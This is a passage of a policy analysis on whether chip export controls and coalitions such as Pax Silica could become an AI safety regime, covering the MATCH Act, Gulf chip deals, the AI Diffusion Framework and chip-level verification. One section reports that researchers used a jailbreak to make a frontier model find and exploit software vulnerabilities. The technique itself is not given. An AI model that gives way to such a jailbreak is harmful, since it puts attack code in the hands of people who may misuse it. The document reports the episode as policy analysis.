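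China can put pressure on the same companies. It has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons, according to CSIS, including export controls that apply abroad and an equivalent of the US Entity List. Under its April 2026 rules against obeying foreign claims of jurisdiction, ASML could break Chinese law by complying with another country's law.

If the MATCH Act took effect and Washington refused ASML permission to repair a machine at SMIC, ASML would break American law by doing the repair. But if Beijing had forbidden compliance with the American ban, ASML would break Chinese law by refusing the repair because of that ban. A Dutch ban would avoid this conflict, as Just Security argues, but China might still retaliate. Chinese officials protested when the Netherlands extended its controls in January 2025, although the Dutch announcement did not mention China.

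Taiwan has accepted American law in another way, by committing in Article 5.2 of its trade agreement with the United States to adopt the foreign direct product rule. It had already promised, after the October 2022 controls, to support the rule's enforcement. Once the rule is in Taiwanese law, a Taiwanese company that refuses a sale because of it will be obeying its own government. But the United States wrote the rule, and if Taiwan must also adopt later amendments, Washington could change Taiwan's regulations by changing its own.

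### Can one member's law hold a group together?

The MATCH Act would create something closer to an American export control system with foreign enforcement than to a suppliers group, whose members settle its rules together. American officials would draw up the list of controlled equipment each year and judge whether each ally's controls were equivalent. If they concluded that an ally had weakened its controls after earning relief, the United States would restore its own within 60 days. An ally could choose whether its own officials or American ones enforced the policy, but it would have no vote on the policy.

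The United States put heavy pressure on its partners in CoCom too, but each of them could veto a change to the embargo. The MATCH Act would give allies no such veto. They also couldn't stop Washington from loosening its own controls, so the Netherlands might have to refuse to sell lithography machines to Chinese factories while the United States let NVIDIA sell its H200 to Chinese customers.

There is still a reasonable case for compulsion. One supplier that refuses to cooperate can undo everyone else's controls, and voluntary coordination in 2023 gave Chinese companies months to stockpile. The bill also allows the United States to lift its controls on an ally that adopts equivalent ones. If the pressure led the Netherlands and Japan to create powers over servicing and restricted buyers, they could keep those powers after the American law expired and use them in a group they had helped design.

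But American law can't entirely replace allied cooperation. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. CEPA warns Washington against applying too many controls abroad and coercing allies into aligning their rules. ASML would probably obey an American ban, but catching smaller suppliers that ignore it depends on customs officers and investigators in their own countries. A government that considers the ban illegitimate has little reason to pay for that work.

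The Senate text calls a negotiated agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable way to align controls, but leaves officials to work out the incentives. One of the least expensive would be to let allies that adopt the controls help write the annual list. Washington would then have to accept that the Netherlands could sometimes block an American proposal.

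## Pax Silica and American AI export packages

While Congress debates how hard to press the allies, the State Department has brought them into Pax Silica, a much larger voluntary coalition. It began in December 2025 as an agreement among seven countries to build secure supply chains for AI, and now includes every state on Belfield's minimum list except Taiwan, which takes part without signing. The Commerce Department runs a related programme that helps American companies sell AI abroad in complete packages. Both affect who gets AI chips, but neither is a suppliers group, because the participants haven't agreed on what to export, to whom and on what terms.

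### From seven signatories to 27

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed and runs Pax Silica. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories. These figures seem to include states that joined later, since the UAE and Qatar signed in January 2026 and the Netherlands signed in June.

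Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May, as The Gilmer Mirror reported in *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The biggest change for chip supply came at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, when the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were also due to sign that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

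Reports from the summit give different totals for the number of signatories. Jewish Insider gave 22, Helberg told the news agency IANS in *AI security* (2026) that it was 24, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Helberg's and ITIF's figures agree if he counted only countries and ITIF included the EU. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new signatories that week, which brings Norway's fifteen to 25. Jewish Insider's figure comes from the first day, so it probably missed some of the new signatories. By late 2026 the total had reached 27 (26 countries and the EU).

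The separate figure of 35 counts signatories to a statement on AI policy, which governments could sign without joining Pax Silica. Estonia signed it but is only an observer of the coalition, according to the Estonian foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Taiwan, which sent its deputy minister of digital affairs to Washington, is a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

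### What the founding declaration commits members to

Two days after Singapore signed the declaration, its Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it "non-binding" in the *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The wording supports that description, since the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" in the Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* but don't promise any particular action. They hope to cooperate on almost everything AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks and frontier models.

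Only one passage comes close to export control. In it, the signatories accept that they should help one another enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own controls, so South Korea could sign without adding anything to its control list.

The declaration covers supply in more detail. Signatories will "endeavour" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy, which is weaker than a guarantee. The text doesn't define a trusted partner or explain how a country could become one. It also describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to security and prosperity, but doesn't define what makes a system trustworthy.

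### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten, and *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), published on 3 December, lists no others.

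The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan are not among the ten signatories, although a group would need all three to control every step of chip production. They did not necessarily refuse to sign. Helberg convened the signing at a "Founders Retreat", and all ten signatories were early members, while the Netherlands and Germany had joined less than five months before. Taiwan hasn't signed the original declaration either.

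Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the contents from a State Department release. The signatories adopted a common framework for identifying two kinds of asset that need protection:

- Sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could bring them a significant military or intelligence advantage, give them undue economic leverage, or threaten national or economic security.
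- Critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

A common framework brings states closer to a common list, but leaves them much to agree on. Officials from two countries could apply the same definition and disagree about an immersion DUV machine, because what counts as "undue economic leverage" is a matter of opinion. The phrase also covers much more than weapons. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein wanted their regime to have wider purposes of this kind, but they also wanted members to promise not to use controls for protectionism.

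The governments proposed five working groups to turn the framework into practical cooperation. They would deal with:

1. policies that favour innovation;
2. the use of advanced AI in important industries;
3. cooperation on supply chains;
4. secure industrial hubs;
5. the security and resilience of the technology.

The fifth group would be the natural place to negotiate a list of controlled chips and machines. So far, the declaration only calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and puts no immediate restrictions on trade, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The State Department says the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it", which is a fair description if the working groups produce something.

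The release also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout, where the founding declaration used "artificial intelligence". The ten governments want to secure the supply chain for superintelligence, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop anyone from building.

### Announced money and the Panama project

The State Department announced on 26 March 2026 that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Congress has to provide the American share, but Bureaucracy Times found no record showing how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for the 2027 budget calls for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica.

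The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a cargo-verification system that would start in Panama. A shipper would submit a cargo manifest, customs declaration and other records. Software would compare them and estimate the risk, and cryptographic checks would help confirm that the shipment was the one described. Customs officers could then let approved cargo through faster and have more time to inspect the rest.

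Helberg announced $50 million for the system at the June summit. In August, the department invited applications for up to three awards of at most $50 million each and gave applicants eight days to apply. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero. Bureaucracy Times notes that this doesn't prove the money was unavailable, but as of 17 November it had not been able to verify that anyone had received an award or that operations had begun. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives the sum requested from Congress as $50 billion, almost certainly a slip for $50 million.

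Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, thinks this kind of tracking could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. It might, but a scheme that rewards honest shippers with faster clearance does little about smugglers, who can stay out of it or use another port. The system would help more with enforcement if it expanded. Bean reports that a second phase would include Indonesia, which isn't a member of Pax Silica but is one of the five countries that the US commerce secretary singled out in November for a high risk of chip diversion.

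### What the AI Opportunity statement says about regulation

At the June summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which has three parts, on regulation, international cooperation and private industry. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI.

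The statement is milder than MLex's summary of it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. It doesn't mention strict regulation, and no signatory promises to repeal a law or refrain from passing one. A government could sign it and still require safety tests for frontier models, arguing that people won't trust untested ones.

Helberg's own explanation is closer to MLex's reading. He told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Signatories also don't agree to test models for dangerous capabilities, report large training runs or let inspectors into data centres, which supports the same reading. They do agree to advance "trusted" models, including open-source ones. Advancing open-source models could conflict with O'Keefe's suggestion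 that a group might one day withhold the weights of dangerous models, because nobody can withhold weights that a developer has already published.

So the statement wouldn't legally prevent its signatories from joining a safety-conditioned regime, but opponents of such a regime could cite it. For example, a company fighting a law like the one Belfield proposes could point out that its government had promised a pro-growth environment.

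In the same month, the American government also restricted AI models themselves. The Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. Helberg said the government was being careful with the release of advanced models to protect friends and partners from cyberattacks. A safety-conditioned regime needs to be able to refuse access on grounds of risk, as the United States did here. But Washington made the decision alone and applied it equally to people from the countries that had just signed the statement.

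### The American AI Exports Program

Signatories of the AI Opportunity statement also agreed to explore "opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". A stack is the set of layers an AI service needs, from chips to finished applications. The United States already had a programme for exporting its own stack, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The programme is meant to get other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models instead of depending on those of America's adversaries.

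The order defines a full-stack package as one that contains:

- chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking;
- data pipelines and labelling systems;
- AI models and systems;
- measures to keep those models and systems secure;
- applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or agriculture.

Companies apply to the export programme as a consortium. Their proposal has to identify the countries or regions they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. A chosen consortium can get government support such as loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and technical assistance. The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025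 by asking for public comments on how it should work.

Suppose a consortium offers a health ministry a data centre full of NVIDIA processors, a cloud company to run it, an American model and software for reading scans. If the Commerce Department chose the package, the consortium might get a loan guarantee that let it undercut a Chinese bid. It would still have to comply with American export controls, including any licence required for the chips.

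The programme could strengthen American leverage even if nobody planned it as a suppliers group. A country that buys a whole package depends on the supplier for cloud services, model updates and support, which gives the supplier the same kind of leverage that O'Keefe saw in remote access. The order contains no rule on when the United States would use this leverage, and no criterion on whether the buyer regulates frontier AI.

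### Chips for the Gulf

The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia resemble what the programme is meant to produce, although they began before the order and the United States licensed the chips separately. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it with American partners. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. During the same trip, Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large purchases from NVIDIA.

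The Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

These sales are the closest existing practice to making chip supply conditional on AI safety, because they already come with conditions. The announced conditions cover where the chips go, who can use them and how much the buyer invests in the United States. They would not stop G42 from training a dangerous model on properly guarded chips. Under Belfield's agreement, the suppliers would instead ask whether the UAE had a working law on frontier AI and whether an international agency had checked it.

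The deals also suggest that buyers will accept a lot of scrutiny. In February 2026, G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A company that already documents its security for American officials could probably document its safety tests too. Belfield worried that the Gulf states would resent a chip agreement. They still might, but so far they have negotiated the conditions and accepted them.

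No country seems to have gained access to these chips by joining Pax Silica. The UAE got its licence about two months before it signed the declaration, and Saudi Arabia, which has not signed, got the same allowance.

### A list, a rule of refusal and a safety condition

An arrangement counts as a suppliers group if its members have a common list of controlled goods and have agreed when to refuse a sale. To count as a safety-conditioned regime, it must also let buyers qualify by meeting AI safety rules.

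| | Common list | Rule of refusal | AI safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | No, only broad sectors | No; members cooperate in enforcing their own policies | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Not yet; a shared framework for identifying sensitive technologies | No; a call for stronger national enforcement | No |
| American AI Exports Program | The US control list | US licensing decisions | Packages must include security measures, but buyers need no frontier AI law |
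| Gulf chip deals | The US control list | US licensing decisions | Security and reporting requirements only |

Pax Silica fails all three tests, as expected of a trusted-supplier pact. The export programme and the Gulf deals include a list and a power to refuse, but the United States alone controls both the list and the power.

The coalition has the means to act as a suppliers group. Its 27 signatories include the whole blocking set for six of the nine production steps examined earlier: chip design, design software, EUV photoresist, EUV machines, etching and deposition tools, and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's participation would add wafers, foundry work and packaging. Even the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration include every main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, so they could act as a suppliers group immediately if they agreed on a rule.

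Most of the other members would contribute little to a refusal. CEPA's finding that Singapore and Israel hold no significant chokepoint also applies to Greece, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. These members matter for other reasons, such as minerals, ports, capital or markets. But each would have a veto if Pax Silica adopted export rules by consensus, and 27 members is not far short of Wassenaar's 42. A smaller group inside the coalition would be easier to run. The San Francisco signatories have shown that some members can go ahead without the rest, though a group for controlling chips would need the Netherlands and Germany much more than it would need Qatar.

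The United States doesn't treat membership as proof that a country is safe to supply, either. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, it included Singapore in its new licence requirement for countries with a high risk of diversion. This may have been justified, since smugglers can operate in a country whose government is a sincere partner. But it means that signing brings no clear right to buy. A regime that makes supply conditional on safety would have to offer that right, or states would have little reason to accept its rules.

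### Objections from Paris and Beijing

EU governments argued for weeks about whether to join Pax Silica. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front with the United States, while France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize" Europe and sabotage its technological sovereignty, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. France and several other governments also asked how the initiative would be governed and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment.

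The declaration is not binding, so France has little to fear from it legally. France's commercial worry is better founded. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", and it is hard to see how European cloud and model companies would gain from that. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) takes the opposite view, that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. Shortly before signing, the Commission had adopted a package of measures to promote that sovereignty, including a new Chips Act.

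Helberg responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that Israel and the UAE have used American technology to build their own strong technology sectors. He also describes Pax Silica as "a two-way street" whose members can help set its priorities. The examples are reasonable, but both countries had money, talent or a close relationship with Washington before Pax Silica existed. A poorer member may have less say. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

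China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries shouldn't form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow development and take markets away from other countries' companies. It also quotes Elcano's description of Pax Silica as a set of principles "still without an implementation mechanism".

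Those two criticisms conflict, because a pact that can't be implemented won't cut China out of anything. Elcano was also writing in January, before the governments proposed any working groups. The editorial makes a stronger point by citing a CSIS finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" on AI regulation rather than choosing sides. If so, a signature on a Pax Silica document is weak evidence that a government would refuse a Chinese order when asked to.

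The charge of exclusion would be harder to answer if Pax Silica became a suppliers group without adding a way for other states to qualify. China currently can't gain access to chips by changing its conduct, and neither declaration suggests what change would be enough. Offering to sell to any state that met published safety rules would at least answer the complaint that a few countries hand out access as a privilege, even if China rejected the rules.

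### The defence from ORF America

Bean considers Pax Silica the best available multilateral arrangement for keeping the American lead in technology, despite listing the usual complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. On this view, the looseness is useful because Washington can sign one general declaration with everyone and then make a separate bargain with each partner, such as over minerals with one and chip packaging with another.

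Bilateral deals with Washington work well for investment, where each project can succeed without the others, but badly for refusing sales. The United States could reach excellent agreements with Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands could still fill the order. A suppliers group depends on the suppliers' promises to one another, which these deals do not contain.

Bean also concedes that the coalition has produced few tangible results. Among them are the Panama project and the Foundry School, a training scheme for engineers and manufacturers that the State Department is setting up with Stanford University. Bean wants the administration to announce investments, mineral purchase agreements or construction work by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026, and warns that the effort to keep China and Russia from dominating these technologies will suffer if partners don't see clear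 benefits.

ORF America's earlier article *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests what such a benefit could look like. If the members want a company in Canada or Australia to build a plant for a material such as gallium, the US Defense Department could sign a contract to buy the plant's output for 20 years. China has shown that it will withhold gallium in a dispute over chips, so such a plant would make it easier for the allies to keep a common policy on exports. The contract would also be a legally enforceable promise, which neither declaration contains.

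## Can security controls on chips become an AI safety regime?

Governments built today's chip controls mainly to hold China back. The safety proposals assume that governments can later use the same controls to make AI safer, which is the fifth premise of the argument for a suppliers group. Belfield calls the export controls a foundation for other goals and suggests that governments extend them to encourage safe AI development. O'Keefe describes the export controls in Chips for Peace as a natural "broadening and deepening" of what Washington and its allies already do.

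Governments don't have to decide yet whether to use chip controls for AI safety, which is part of the appeal. Belfield expects the United States and its allies to strengthen their controls over the coming years anyway, which would preserve the option of using them to support an international AI agency. But the International Atomic Energy Agency was created about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty made nuclear exports depend on its safeguards. Chip suppliers began by refusing to sell to certain states, and would now have to persuade those states to accept inspectors from an agency that doesn't exist.

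### What would have to change

| | Chip controls today | A safety-conditioned regime |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | National security and foreign policy, with China as the main target | Preventing dangerous AI, whoever develops it |
| Test for refusal | The buyer's country, its owners and any military use | Whether the buyer's country enforces agreed AI safety rules |
| How a refused state could qualify | No published route | Published conditions that any state could meet |
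| Who checks | Each supplier's own officials | A body that no single supplier controls |
| Rules for the suppliers | None on the safety of their own AI | The same safety rules as for buyers |

Washington could make the first three changes alone, by publishing a new purpose, test and route for American exports. The other two would require it to give up some control. Without those two, a buyer might meet every published condition and still depend on the judgment of a government that competes with it in AI.

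### Members that joined for other reasons

Belfield accepts that the other supplier states joined the controls because they were concerned about Chinese capabilities and were allied with the United States. Neither motive gives the Netherlands a reason to refuse machines to a friendly country with a weak AI law. A government that joined to contain China would also find it hard to approve a Chinese order, even if Beijing had met the safety conditions.

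Belfield replies that these governments will come to fear frontier AI itself and will want to protect their own laws on it. They will also want to keep their access to chips, although this gives the group less leverage over a supplier such as the Netherlands than over a buyer.

CoCom offers a partial precedent. After it ended, its members joined Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement and gave up the veto over one another's sales. Supplier states can therefore give their cooperation a new purpose, but the new arrangement may be much weaker. The change would be harder for chips because the rivalry with China hasn't ended, so members would be pursuing security and safety at the same time.

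The two aims do overlap. A developer that guards its models badly is a safety risk and an easy target for Chinese spies, so requiring it to improve its security before it gets more chips serves both aims. Members could start with conditions like this and leave the harder cases, a compliant China and a careless ally, until they have some experience of working together.

### Legal grounds for refusing a careless buyer

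A government also needs a lawful reason to refuse an export. American export law gives fairly broad grounds, covering foreign policy as well as national security. The allies' laws mostly refer to public security, human rights or international peace. A Dutch minister could plausibly argue that a country threatens public security if it lets companies release models that help people design pathogens. The case would be much weaker if the country had merely failed to set up a testing agency.

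Several governments would have to change their laws anyway to match American controls on servicing and named buyers. Adding AI safety as a ground for refusal at the same time would add little difficulty, and South Korea's 2024 amendment may already be broad enough. The legal objection is therefore a reason to start drafting early, but it is a less serious problem than the members' motives.

### Developers inside the leading supplier state

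In 2024, O'Keefe listed the leading frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all American companies. O'Keefe presents this as a source of leverage, but it is also a serious objection to relying on export controls. These controls generally apply when goods or technology leave the country or reach a foreigner, and a company that buys NVIDIA processors and trains a model in Tennessee isn't exporting anything. The supplier states could use them to refuse every careless buyer abroad and still have no control over the companies most likely to build the first dangerous model.

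Both O'Keefe's plan and Belfield's would also require members to regulate their own developers. American legislators might accept stricter rules more readily if foreign competitors couldn't benefit from those rules. But most of the early safety benefit would come from domestic law, so a group that adopted only the export controls would get little of it.

The United States currently has little to show its partners. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the standard is secret, a foreign government asked to meet it can't tell whether American companies do.

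### An offer to states already refused

Since American chip controls on China began in 2022, Washington has restricted, permitted, taxed and again restricted particular chips, so Beijing has little reason to believe that a promise of supply would outlast the next change of policy. China's own chip industry also makes such a promise less valuable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while overly lenient ones let buyers evade them.

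Suppliers could make the offer more credible by publishing the conditions, setting deadlines for decisions and letting a refused state appeal to a body outside Washington. They could also deliver part of the offer early. The taxonomy mentions the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for an international body that gives countries access to AI. The bank holds low-enriched uranium for states whose normal supply fails. A chip reserve would be harder to maintain because chips become outdated within a few years, so a guaranteed share of computing time might work better.

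This is unlikely to win over China soon, but it could matter more to buyers such as Indonesia or Brazil. If a regime treated those buyers fairly for several years, Beijing would also have some evidence about whether the suppliers keep their promises.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States has once written a worldwide rule that tied the quantity of chips a buyer could get to its security. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, and then eased or tightened that requirement for three groups of countries:

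- A short list of low-risk countries faced no national limit.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau remained under the strictest controls.
- Every other country had an allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would count exports against it.

PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* explains that data centres the Bureau approved as "validated end users" could receive larger quantities of chips, subject to security conditions. The framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

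The conditions covered the security of chips and model weights, not whether a model was safe to release. The Bureau justified the whole framework on national security and foreign policy grounds (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). But the structure was close to what a regime that tied chip access to AI safety would need, since a buyer could get more chips by accepting obligations and proving that it met them. A later government could in principle have added safety tests to those obligations.

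The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it. A data-centre company that had spent four months preparing its application gained nothing from that work. The Bureau said the rule had "stifled American innovation". It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

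The framework is good evidence that existing American export law can support chip quotas and conditions for nearly the whole world, and that one election can undo them. It provides almost no evidence on whether such conditions work, because the main requirements never took effect.

An agreement among several suppliers should last longer, since each government would have to change its own rules to end it. But American companies are among the suppliers at seven of the nine production steps examined earlier. If the United States left, the remaining members could still withhold Dutch lithography machines, but withholding finished chips would be much harder.

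### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law for something much closer to AI safety. An order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in that time.

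The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model; Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

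In late June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

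This outcome suggests that export law can enforce a safety condition quickly. The threat of lost sales produced a better safeguard and a set of promises within 18 days. It also affected an American developer, which partly answers the objection that export controls don't reach domestic companies. But that effect was accidental. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans could have kept using the jailbreak while a Dutch hospital lost access. A safety rule has no reason to distinguish users by nationality, since an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one.

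The size of the safety benefit is also unclear. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, so a person who wanted that kind of help could have switched to one of them.

### The law behind the June letter

The letter relied on the same power of direct notification that the Bureau had used against NVIDIA's H20. Just Security considers the method familiar but its breadth unprecedented. Officials cited a provision on military intelligence that applies to users from certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but they restricted every foreign national. They also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the officials did not explain which military-intelligence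 uses the models made possible.

Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model remotely is an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The Bureau has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. But the regulations don't treat the possibility of access as a release. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

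Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. A suppliers group that wanted to control access to models would need clear authority in every member state's law. Its legal authority over chips would be clearer, because chips are physical goods that plainly cross a border.

The letter that ended the dispute left the Commerce Department free to impose the controls again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. It set no criteria for doing so and provided no right to a hearing or appeal. That is a poor model for a regime that needs other states to accept its conditions. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to outsiders as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Anthropic supports giving the government power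 to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### What a chip could prove

An international body could rely less on any one government's judgment if chips reported how buyers were using them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. It rates a mechanism "near-term" if engineers could build it without new fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

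| What a supplier might want to check | Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in the approved country | Timed replies to a signal | Near-term |
| The declared chips are still in the data centre | Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Nobody is running a hidden training job | Software that recognises training from power, network and chip use | Deployable if the owner cooperates |
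| Training stays below an agreed limit | A meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| The developer ran a required safety test | A secure area of the chip that certifies what it ran | Requires R&D |
| The model was trained as declared | Records that an inspector can replay | Requires R&D |
| The supplier can cut off a violator | An off-switch in the chip | Requires R&D |

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its secret key to another device. A chip diverted from Europe to China would take tens of milliseconds longer to answer, which is far easier to detect than the few microseconds Belfield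 suggests. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run the checks for less than $1 million over several years.

But a location check can't show what a chip is computing, and most safety conditions depend on that. Software that recognises training has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. A meter on the chip would measure computation more directly. The H100 already counts its operations, but its owner can reach those counters through the chip's internal software. One proposed alternative would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. They would fit easily, using only about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors, but making them secure would be difficult.

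A safety-conditioned regime needs much better security than ordinary licensing, because the buyer may be a state with its own chip laboratories. According to the taxonomy, such a state could defeat the protection on individual chips but couldn't do so economically on thousands. The realistic aim is a chip that shows signs of tampering, like a seal at a nuclear site. Someone would still have to check the chips in person, so better hardware would reduce the number of inspections but not eliminate them.

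Rough estimates also suggest that the suppliers have little room for delay. The taxonomy cites an estimate that the harder mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If serious work began now, they would be in wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The taxonomy estimates that the suppliers will lose the power to require them around 2032 in the pessimistic case and around 2036 in the optimistic one.

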